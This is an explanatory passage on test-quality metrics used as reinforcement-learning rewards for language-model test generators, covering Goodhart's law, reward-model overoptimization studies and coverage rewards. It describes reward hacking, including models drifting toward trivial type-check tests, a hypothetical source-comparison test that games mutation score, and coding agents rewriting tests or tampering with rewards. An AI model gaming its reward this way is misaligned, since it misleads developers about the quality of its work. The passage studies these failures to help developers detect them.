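# Test-quality metrics that lose monitoring value once used as training rewards

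## How test generators are scored and rewarded

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one function on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers write unit tests to catch faults before release and to notice when a later change breaks working code. Large language models can now write them too, and several research groups train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program computes a numerical reward for each output and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is usually a test-quality metric, such as the share of the model's tests that a correct program passes. When training raises the same metric that developers used to judge the tests, the score can go up because the tests got better or because the model found an easier way to raise the score.

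*LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), divides every test into a setup, an input and an oracle, which decides whether the function behaved acceptably. An oracle can wrongly accept a program or wrongly reject one. The survey's example is a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the oracle checks only the returned copy, it accepts a program that also reorders the original. An oracle that accepts only one particular order among equal items will reject some correct programs.

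A test generator is a model that writes such tests, usually a whole suite at once, from a description of the task and sometimes from the function's code as well. The main reason to train one is to use its tests to evaluate other programs. Developers already use unit tests as the reward when they train code generators, the models that write solutions, but good tests are laborious to write by hand, as Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) point out in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, add that one suite can evaluate any number of candidate programs and that writing a useful test is often much easier than solving the problem. Better tests also seem to make better training signals. *ATGen* (2025) reports that a small code generator became markedly stronger when the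 reward came from the paper's trained test generator than when it came from two baseline generators.

### The metrics

Most of the metrics need a reference solution, a program that everyone agrees to treat as correct. Assertion accuracy is the simplest of them:

assertion accuracy = tests that the reference solution passes ÷ all tests in the suite

Wang and colleagues call the share of a suite's tests that are correct "unit test accuracy", Lee and colleagues call it "validity", and Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) call it "correctness" in *Ockhamareto*. Lee and colleagues also change the denominator, because a suite with a single trivial test would otherwise score a perfect 1. They divide by the number of tests or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, so with a minimum of ten, a single correct test earns 0.1. Neither version considers whether the tests reject wrong programs. Wang and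 colleagues warn that rewarding tests only for accepting correct code encourages trivial tests.

Bug-detection rate brings in the wrong programs. A code generator writes several solutions to the task, the reference solution filters out the invalid tests, and the surviving tests run on every solution:

bug-detection rate = sampled programs that fail at least one valid test ÷ all sampled programs

Lee and colleagues call this the discrimination reward. In their figure, three of five tests pass on the reference solution, and four of six sampled programs fail at least one of those three, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.667. The formula printed in their paper has one indicator inverted, but their prose and figure agree with the version above. The denominator includes correct programs, so the maximum score depends on the skill of the code generator. If two of the six programs are correct, even a flawless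 suite scores only 0.667.

Mutation score replaces the sampled programs with mutants, copies of the reference solution that each contain one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign turned into a minus:

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one valid test ÷ all mutants

Mutation scoring also needs the filter for valid tests, since a test with a wrong expected value would reject nearly every mutant for the wrong reason. Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can reject them. Unless they are removed from the pool, the maximum score stays below 1. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mutation score tracked the detection of real faults more closely than coverage did. Mutation score and bug-detection rate can overlap, since for one of their benchmarks Huang and colleagues use wrong submissions by human contestants in place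 of mutants.

Coverage is the cheapest metric, and it needs no reference solution:

coverage = lines (or branches) that the tests execute ÷ all lines (or branches) in the program

Code coverage records which code ran, but not whether a test checked the result. Huang and colleagues give the example of an assertion that only requires that f(x) not return None, which can execute much of a function but hardly distinguishes correct from faulty behaviour.

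Best-of-N selection puts the tests to work. A code generator writes N candidate programs, each candidate runs on each of the m generated tests, and every pass counts one point:

score of candidate j = number of the m generated tests that candidate j passes

The candidate with the highest score is selected, and the test generator's Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks on which the selected candidate is correct. Wang and colleagues use 16 candidates and 16 tests. No reference solution is available at selection time, so invalid tests count toward the scores along with valid ones. Best-of-N accuracy is a downstream score that measures how well the tests pick out correct candidates. It also depends on the quality of the candidates, so two test generators can be compared fairly only on the same pool.

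### Two suites for one function

A small function shows how far these metrics can disagree. It computes a shipping charge for a parcel that weighs a whole number of kilograms:

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

A function calculates a parcel's delivery price as a base fee of 5 plus 2 for every kilogram above ten, and doubles the total for express delivery. Two test suites call it with the same four inputs: a 4 kg parcel and a 12 kg parcel, each with and without express delivery. Suite A compares each result with an exact price, 5 and 9 for standard delivery and 10 and 14 for express. The 14 should be 18, which the function returns, because whoever wrote that test doubled the base fee but forgot to double the surcharge. Suite B checks only that each result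 is an integer.

| Mutant | Suite A (valid tests) | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| base fee 5 becomes 6 | rejects | passes |
| `weight > 10` becomes `weight >= 10` (equivalent) | passes | passes |
| `weight > 10` becomes `weight > 11` | passes | passes |
| surcharge subtracted, not added | rejects | passes |
| surcharge rate 2 becomes 3 | rejects | passes |
| `2 * (weight - 10)` becomes `2 + (weight - 10)` | passes | passes |
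| `weight - 10` becomes `weight - 11` | rejects | passes |
| `cost * 2` becomes `cost / 2` | rejects | rejects |
| `cost * 2` becomes `cost + 2` | rejects | passes |
| second `if` becomes `elif` | passes | passes |

Suite A rejects six of the ten mutants, and suite B rejects only the one whose division yields a fraction. Suite B has the higher assertion accuracy (1.00 against 0.75), but suite A has the higher mutation score (0.60 against 0.10). Both suites have 100% coverage.

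In this example, mutation score is the better guide to how well a suite works for best-of-N selection. The pool has eleven candidates, the original function and its ten mutants, and two of them are correct (the original and the equivalent mutant). Ties are broken at random. Under suite B, ten candidates tie for first place, so the chance of picking a correct one is 1 in 5. Under suite A, six tie, and the chance is 1 in 3. One of those six ties with the correct program only by accident, because the mutant with `weight - 11` returns 14 for the heavy express parcel, which is the wrong expected value in the faulty test. If the 14 in the test is corrected to 18, suite A rejects seven mutants, four candidates tie, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. Assertion accuracy is therefore a reasonable goal, but a poor one on its own.

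### Reward and monitor

Most of the published systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares outputs for the same task with one another. The test generator writes K suites for one function (Huang and colleagues use eight), a sandbox executes all of them, and each suite receives a reward r. The training signal for suite i is its advantage over the group:

advantage of suite i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) ÷ K

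The update makes suites with a positive advantage more likely and suites with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Suppose suites A and B were the whole group. With assertion accuracy as the reward, the mean is 0.875, A has an advantage of −0.125 and B of +0.125, and the model learns to write type checks. With mutation score as the reward, A has an advantage of +0.25 and B of −0.25.

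Developers can also use a metric as a monitor, watching it during training to decide whether the tests are improving, when to stop, and which version of the model to keep. Problems arise when the same metric is also the training reward. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) observe in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a model, by definition, turns a measure into a target. This is easy to overlook with test generators, because their rewards come from executing code and look objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, identify narrowness as the weakness of such verifiable rewards, because the check is exact but covers only part of what the developer wants, and optimisation exploits the part it leaves out.

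### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general principle is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. Central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had moved in step with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

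*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under the law, and all four have counterparts in test writing.

Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever a metric is noisy. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so a very high score probably includes a good deal of lucky error. Suite A's heavy parcel weighs 12 kg, and one mutant escapes because 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 give the same surcharge at that weight. With a 13 kg parcel, the suite would have rejected seven mutants, even if its writer were no better at testing. Picking the top scorer among many suites therefore partly means picking lucky inputs such as the 13 kg parcel. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

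In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the earlier relation between metric and goal no longer holds. An untrained model writes many tests with plainly wrong expected values, so among its suites, higher assertion accuracy generally means a better suite. Close to 100%, that can change, because the surest way to get a perfect score is to assert almost nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes abruptly.

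Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric correlates with a goal, but intervening on the metric does not advance the goal. Careful programmers tend to write test suites that both execute more lines and check more results, so coverage correlates with fault detection. A model that adds calls without checking their results raises coverage but not fault detection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with answer length. If informative answers run long, length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information.

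In adversarial Goodhart, a second actor has different aims from whoever chose the metric. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. A test generator whose prompt includes the function's source code could write a test that checks whether the program under test has the same source text. The reference solution would pass, and all ten shipping mutants would fail, even the equivalent one. The test would also reject every correct program written differently. It is debatable whether a model in training has aims in this sense, but the cobra example only requires that a reward change what the actor does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its own models as too weak for such manipulation and warned that later models might manage it. By 2026, Wang, Tian and colleagues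 had listed rewritten tests and tampered rewards among the typical exploits of coding agents.

These kinds of effects occur together in practice. Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects, so they can appear even without training, when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several finished suites. Training also changes the model that writes the suites.

### Four forms of degradation

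Manheim and Garrabrant classify the causes of metric failure, but these are hard to identify from a training curve. A developer can see that a metric has stopped being informative, which happens in four recognisable ways.

Saturation means that the metric reaches its ceiling. If every suite passes the reference solution on every test, assertion accuracy stays at 1.00 whether the tests improve or get worse. A saturated reward also provides no training signal, because all members of a GRPO group have an advantage of zero. The ceiling can be below 1. For the shipping function, it is 0.90 because of the equivalent mutant. Saturation is the easiest form to spot because it shows in the metric's own curve.

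Decoupling means that the metric keeps rising while the downstream score does not. The metric's curve alone doesn't show this, so detecting it requires a second measurement, such as Best-of-N accuracy on a fixed pool of candidates.

In a reversal, the metric rises while the downstream score falls. If a model switched from suites like A to suites like B, for example, assertion accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, but the chance of selecting a correct program would fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies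 occur.

Scale drift differs from the others because the metric may keep the same value while the test quality it represents changes. Suppose a code generator writes ten programs for a task, eight of them wrong, and a suite rejects six of the wrong ones. The bug-detection rate is 0.6, and the suite has missed two faulty programs. After further training, the code generator gets only six of ten wrong, and a new suite rejects all six. The rate is still 0.6, although the new suite missed none. Comparing bug-detection rates across a training run therefore requires a fixed set of programs, and comparing mutation scores requires a fixed set of mutants.

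### Held-out problems and held-out metrics

Machine-learning researchers routinely test models on problems not seen in training, which exposes memorisation but not ways of inflating a metric that work on any problem. Huang and colleagues, for instance, train on about 10,500 Python functions and then measure mutation score on 2,126 others from the same source, as well as on four further benchmarks. A model that had merely memorised the training functions would do badly on these tests. But a model that had learned to check only return types would still have an assertion accuracy near 1.00, because such checks work on any function.

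A held-out metric, which developers use only to monitor training and never include in the reward, guards against the second danger. In a run that rewards assertion accuracy, for example, best-of-N accuracy is a held-out metric even if developers compute it on training problems. If the run rewards mutation score, that score is still a rewarded metric when computed on unseen functions. Held-out metrics and held-out problems are independent safeguards, and a sound evaluation uses both.

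Some measurements are only partly held out, because they apply the rewarded formula to faults from a different source. Huang and colleagues, for example, reward the rejection of artificial mutants and then evaluate on wrong programs written by human contestants. For generators that train against an adapting code generator, Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the test generator and trying it on new tasks, an independent pool of faulty programs, and code from other families of models. Such checks can expose a generator that has specialised in one sort of fault, but they are weaker than a held-out metric when the exploit does not depend on the faults. The source-comparison test, for instance, would reject every human mistake in the pool and score perfectly.

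## How a rewarded score parts from its target when the true score is known

Decoupling and reversal are hard to demonstrate with test generators, because nobody has a true score for test quality to compare with the rewarded metric. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI faced the same problem with chat models in 2022, and avoided it by choosing their own standard to treat as the true score. Developers commonly train chat models with a reward model, a language model whose extra output is a number rating a response. It learns from pairs of responses to predict which one a person will prefer. Measuring how far a reward model strays from real preferences takes a great many human labels, which are expensive.

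### The gold-model experiment

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They were made smaller than the gold model to imitate real training, where, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Gao and colleagues optimised a language model, the policy, against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training. The gold score was never part of the reward, so it was an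 ideal held-out metric.

They optimised either by Best-of-N selection among n responses, ranked by proxy score instead of passed tests, or by reinforcement learning. To put both on one scale, the experiment uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting one:

KL = average, over responses from the optimised policy, of log (probability under the optimised policy ÷ probability under the starting policy)

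For Best-of-N no measurement is necessary, because KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues work with the square root, d = √KL, which behaves like an ordinary distance. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Two formulas then fit the gold score R:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

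Here α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. Setting the slope to zero shows that the Best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the peak score.) The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

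This worked example uses invented values for Best-of-N, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, because the paper shows α and β only as points on graphs. It also assumes that the proxy score rises by exactly 1 per unit of distance, although the real proxy curves bend slightly.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL | Distance d, also the proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
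| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 147 responses. Beyond that, it falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Choosing among 60,000 responses yields about the same gold score as choosing among four, although the proxy score is four times as high.

Gao and colleagues settled on the Best-of-N formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula's prediction matched the results. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) contains a small replication with other models. With proxies trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples, the gold score again rose and then fell as the number of samples increased.

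The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing from ten responses picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With a hundred responses, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

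### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow more optimisation before the gold score declines. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. By the formula, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. More labels also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same data did not change the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially, because the extra data gave the proxy new information about the gold model's preferences.

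Policy size and a KL penalty mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty, which is often used to train test generators, raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL but did not improve the gold score. In effect, it only stopped the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

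KL was also a poor measure for comparing the methods, since reinforcement learning needs far more KL than Best-of-N for a similar effect. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score.

The paper also calculates the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy k times during a run. If α and β stay constant and the distances are additive, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The experiments did not test this prediction.

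Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in the gold score grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

In this argument, a policy within a KL budget of K can gain at most in proportion to √K, which agrees with the early, nearly straight part of the 2022 curves. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain the data can support, so it levels off and does not describe the fall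 after the peak.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 labeled comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two logarithmic forms fits better for that proxy, but √(log M) fits significantly better for the larger ones. Returns diminish steeply under either form. A 500-fold increase in labels, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. However, they used no human labels and trained no policy, only selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed pool.

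In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing and measured them with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes on stories. The proxies were judges that compare two stories and name the better one, either after reasoning or immediately. On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but they were usually worse as rewards. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained on the direct-answer judge reached the higher peak gold rating. In one run, a policy rewarded by a specially trained reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. That was below the 542 reached by a policy rewarded by the same judge without special training. In another experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy was a better reward than a later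 version of itself with 82.3%.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, which weakens the comparison. But it still shows that a score's agreement with the truth on a fixed sample is a poor guide to how well the score will track the truth once it is used as a reward.

### Metric = goal + error

Why should the true score fall at all, and not merely stop rising? The model behind regressional Goodhart, goal plus random error, is a natural place to start. If the two are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected goal is a fixed share of the metric:

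expected goal above average = metric above average × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

With a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the goal accounts for 0.8 of the score's variance. An item that scores 3 points above average is therefore expected to be 2.4 points better than average. The score overstates the item's lead, but the expected goal value always rises with the score. Noise of this kind cannot reverse that relationship, so the falling gold curves must have another cause.

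One candidate is an error with a heavy tail, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, where the probability of an error of size x falls off as x to a fixed negative power. Errors that exceed x then do so by an average amount proportional to x. With an exponent of 3.5, as in one of their simulations, that average is x ÷ 1.5. Suppose selection keeps only items whose metric, the goal plus the error, is above 2. An excellent item (goal 1) needs an error of at least 1, overshoots by 0.67 on average, and ends up at 2.67. A worthless item (goal 0) needs an error of at least 2, overshoots by 1.33 on average, and ends up at 3.33. Worthless items get through less often but score higher on average when they do, so metric and goal are negatively correlated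 among the top scorers. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its value without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when the error is heavy-tailed and the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, selecting a smaller share than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, so picking the best of eight test suites, which selects the top 12.5%, already passes it. If the error is normal and the correlation is still 0.99, their rough formula gives a limit of about one in 50 billion.

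Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the result to training with a KL penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point, by very rarely producing a response with an extreme score, and the true score does not improve. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, loosening the penalty makes the true score grow without limit. The two open reward models they examined had scores that looked light-tailed. By their theorem, such models should not show the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so they conclude that error and true score are probably not independent in practice.

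Test metrics are shares between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. A bounded metric can still mislead if its error depends on the goal. For the two shipping suites, assertion accuracy can serve as the metric and mutation score as a rough stand-in for the goal, with the error being the metric minus the goal. Suite A, which checks exact prices, has an error of 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, while suite B, which only checks types, has an error of 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. The error is larger where the goal is lower, so pushing the metric up favours the worse suite even without a heavy tail.

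### Running into the edge

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how training on a proxy reward can lower the true reward even without random error. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The set of all possible policies is then a solid with flat faces (a polytope), a reward is a direction in that space, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. As long as the proxy and true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both rise while the policy is inside the solid. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it. The part of the proxy's direction that runs along the face can point away from the true reward, and then the true reward falls.

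A hypothetical test generator writes exact-value checks, type checks and broken tests in equal shares. Their true values are 2, 1 and 0, but their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0, because type checks hardly ever fail on correct code. Since the shares must add up to 1, the proxy reward initially rises fastest when type checks replace broken tests. This raises the average proxy reward from 1 to 1.67 and the average true value from 1 to 1.33. Once no broken tests remain, the proxy reward can rise further only if type checks replace exact-value checks. When all the tests are type checks, the average proxy reward is 2 and the average true value is back at 1.

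Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, blending the true reward with a random one to get proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and this was less likely when the angle was small.

Their remedy is an early-stopping rule that requires an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and true reward. Training stops as soon as the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest slope that the proxy allows. In the example, the angle within the triangle is 60 degrees. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first leg and by 0.71 on the second, and the threshold is 0.87 × 1.41 = 1.22, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true value peaks. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25 degrees would have a threshold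 of 0.60 and would keep training as the true value fell. But if the proxy had been accurate, a cautious bound that stopped training at the edge would lose a sixth of the attainable score.

In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Obtaining the bound is the harder problem. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement.

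### From reward models to executed tests

The geometric account applies most directly to test metrics, because its argument holds whether the proxy is a neural network or a program that runs tests. A test generator can write only a limited number of tests per suite, so once it has dealt with the plainly broken ones, it may have to give up useful checks to raise the metric further.

There is no particular reason why test metrics should follow either of the fitted formulas. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, the β term, to reward models that meet responses unlike those they trained on. Running a test against a reference solution does not depend on training data, so the verdict holds however unusual the test is. The error in assertion accuracy comes from its definition, which ignores wrong programs, so it is present from the first training step. The later studies do not settle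 the question, because Raychev and colleagues did not test verifiable tasks such as code, and Aouad and colleagues used a reward model to score answers, although about a third of their training prompts concerned coding.

Executing unit tests seems to give a more reliable reward than a learned model does. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train code generators with learned reward models struggled to match rewards from executed unit tests and often suffered from unstable training and reward hacking. A learned predictor of test quality would bring those problems back.

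The finding about judges still applies to test metrics. Researchers measured the correlation between mutation score and real-fault detection only on the suites they sampled. It need not hold for the suites a model writes after thousands of training updates that reward a higher mutation score, just as a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not predict how well it worked as a reward.

The largest difference is that test quality has no gold score. Even in the 2022 experiment, the gold score was correct only by definition, and Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raychev and colleagues ran into this problem when a second, larger judge compared stories from their two kinds of training and preferred the supposedly better kind in only 42 of 80 cases. If the tests are meant to pick correct programs, Best-of-N accuracy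 on a fixed pool of programs comes closest to a gold score for test generators. But a suite that is excellent for that purpose may be mediocre for a developer who wants to catch later changes to working code.

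## Coverage, style scores and predicted scores as rewards

Test quality has no gold score, so developers reward what they can compute. Scoring mutants is slow. When Huang and colleagues trained their test generator, running tests and scoring mutants took about 60% of the training time. Rewards that are faster to compute need no faulty program. Coverage comes from a single run of the tests, a style score from their text, and a predicted score from a model that guesses what running the tests would show.

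### Coverage and fault detection

A test cannot catch a fault in a line that it never runs, so low coverage is a reliable sign that a suite is missing something. High coverage is harder to interpret. Both shipping suites reached 100%, but their mutation scores were very different. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they drew random suites from the developers' own tests, 1,000 at each of several sizes (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured three kinds of coverage for each suite and the share of mutants it rejected. They treated any mutant that the developers' complete suite missed as equivalent and excluded it, which removed 35% of the mutants in one program.

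Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between coverage and mutation score always fell when they compared only suites of equal size. A larger suite runs more lines and rejects more mutants simply because it contains more tests. When they ignored size, Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a date library. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

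They also calculated a normalised score, which counts only the mutants in code that the suite ran. Suppose suite 1 has 50% coverage and rejects 80% of the mutants it reaches, while suite 2 has 60% coverage and rejects 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, suite 2 has the higher mutation score (42% against 40%), but suite 1 checks the code it runs more thoroughly. At a fixed suite size, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the plain mutation score and a low one with the normalised score. For HSQLDB, a database, the correlation with the normalised score was negative (−0.35) even before they controlled for size, because its high-coverage suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but rejected few of the mutants in it.

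Statement coverage, branch coverage and a much stricter criterion based on combinations of conditions ranked the suites almost identically (τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between any two), so rewarding branch coverage instead of line coverage would probably gain little.

The study is limited because few of its suites reached very high coverage, the only range where some earlier studies had found a link with fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes also discuss a more favourable study by Gopinath and colleagues, which compared about 200 developer-written suites, each for a different Java program. It found that coverage correlated with mutation score and that adding suite size to the model did not improve the fit. Inozemtseva and Holmes suspect that coverage already reflected suite size. GRPO compares several suites for the same function, which is closer to Inozemtseva and Holmes's design than to Gopinath's.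 Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later compared coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing and proposed a way to estimate how likely a suite that fully meets a criterion is to detect a given fault.

Even a moderate correlation may overstate how well coverage works as a training reward, because the random suites were made up of tests people had written to check behaviour. A generator rewarded for coverage can drop those checks without losing reward, which is one reason Huang and colleagues give coverage no weight in their reward.

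### Systems that reward coverage

Coverage is nevertheless a common reward, particularly in hardware verification, where a program called a testbench feeds inputs to a simulated chip design. *CHORUS* (2026) reviews earlier systems that used reinforcement learning to produce tables of input values or trained on pairs of testbenches ranked by coverage. CHORUS itself scores both the model's testbench drafts and its revisions of them.

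*CovR* (2026) fine-tunes a model on synthetic testbenches with high coverage, then applies GRPO with rewards for correct format, successful compilation and execution, and average coverage. Median coverage in the synthetic data was already 100% for four of the five kinds measured, so if the model learns to match those examples, the coverage reward is close to saturation before reinforcement learning begins. CovR also normalises rewards within each group, so a gap between 99% and 100% can affect training as much as a gap between 50% and 100%.

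Coverage is easier to defend as a reward when the model writes only the test inputs and another component judges the outputs, because the model then has no assertions to weaken. A unit-test generator usually writes both the inputs and the assertions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TestDecision*, apply a coverage reward to Python unit tests. Their generator writes one test at a time, with information about what the suite has covered so far. The reward is the coverage that the new test adds, with a penalty if the test fails to execute:

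marginal gain of a test = coverage of the suite with the test − coverage without it

In one example, a function has two independent blocks. A test that runs both blocks has no value if earlier tests already covered both, but it is valuable if earlier tests covered only one.

The paper justifies this step-by-step approach with a theorem. A test never adds more coverage to a large suite than to a smaller suite contained in it, a property called submodularity. Always adding the test with the largest gain therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of tests. The guarantee requires adding the best available test at every step, which a language model can only approximate. The argument also applies to any score that counts distinct items, including rejected mutants, so it is not a reason to prefer coverage to mutation score.

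Before training, Wang and colleagues ran a pilot study that recorded both. Three open models wrote five tests for each of 3,909 Python functions, all in one call, one at a time, or one at a time with feedback on the lines and branches still uncovered. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Change in procedure | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
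| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | one call → one at a time | +3.30 | +4.75 | +1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | coverage feedback added | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| CodeLlama-7B | one call → one at a time | +5.96 | +3.11 | +1.65 |
| CodeLlama-7B | coverage feedback added | −2.17 | +0.02 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | one call → one at a time | +3.77 | −0.04 | +1.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | coverage feedback added | −0.92 | +2.58 | −1.08 |

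Writing the tests one at a time raised mutation score by only about a third as much as line coverage. In the last row, branch coverage rose while mutation score fell, and the share of syntactically valid tests dropped from 96.5% to 90.5%. Here prompting alone moved coverage and mutation score in opposite directions, but the differences are small and come from a single row, so this is weak evidence.

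Wang and colleagues report that branch coverage rose by at least 38% relative to the base models (the upper figure is 52% in the abstract and 66% in the introduction) and that the trained system found 58% to 95% more bugs. Bug detection, which was held out from the reward, therefore improved along with coverage. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the coverage reward, because the share of tests that executed successfully also rose, to between 4 and 6.5 times its earlier level, which was only 9% to 18% in the pilot study. Several times as many working tests would find more bugs even if coverage were a useless reward. These figures compare only untrained and trained models, so they do not show whether bug detection levelled off earlier than coverage.

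### RLSQM and rewards for style

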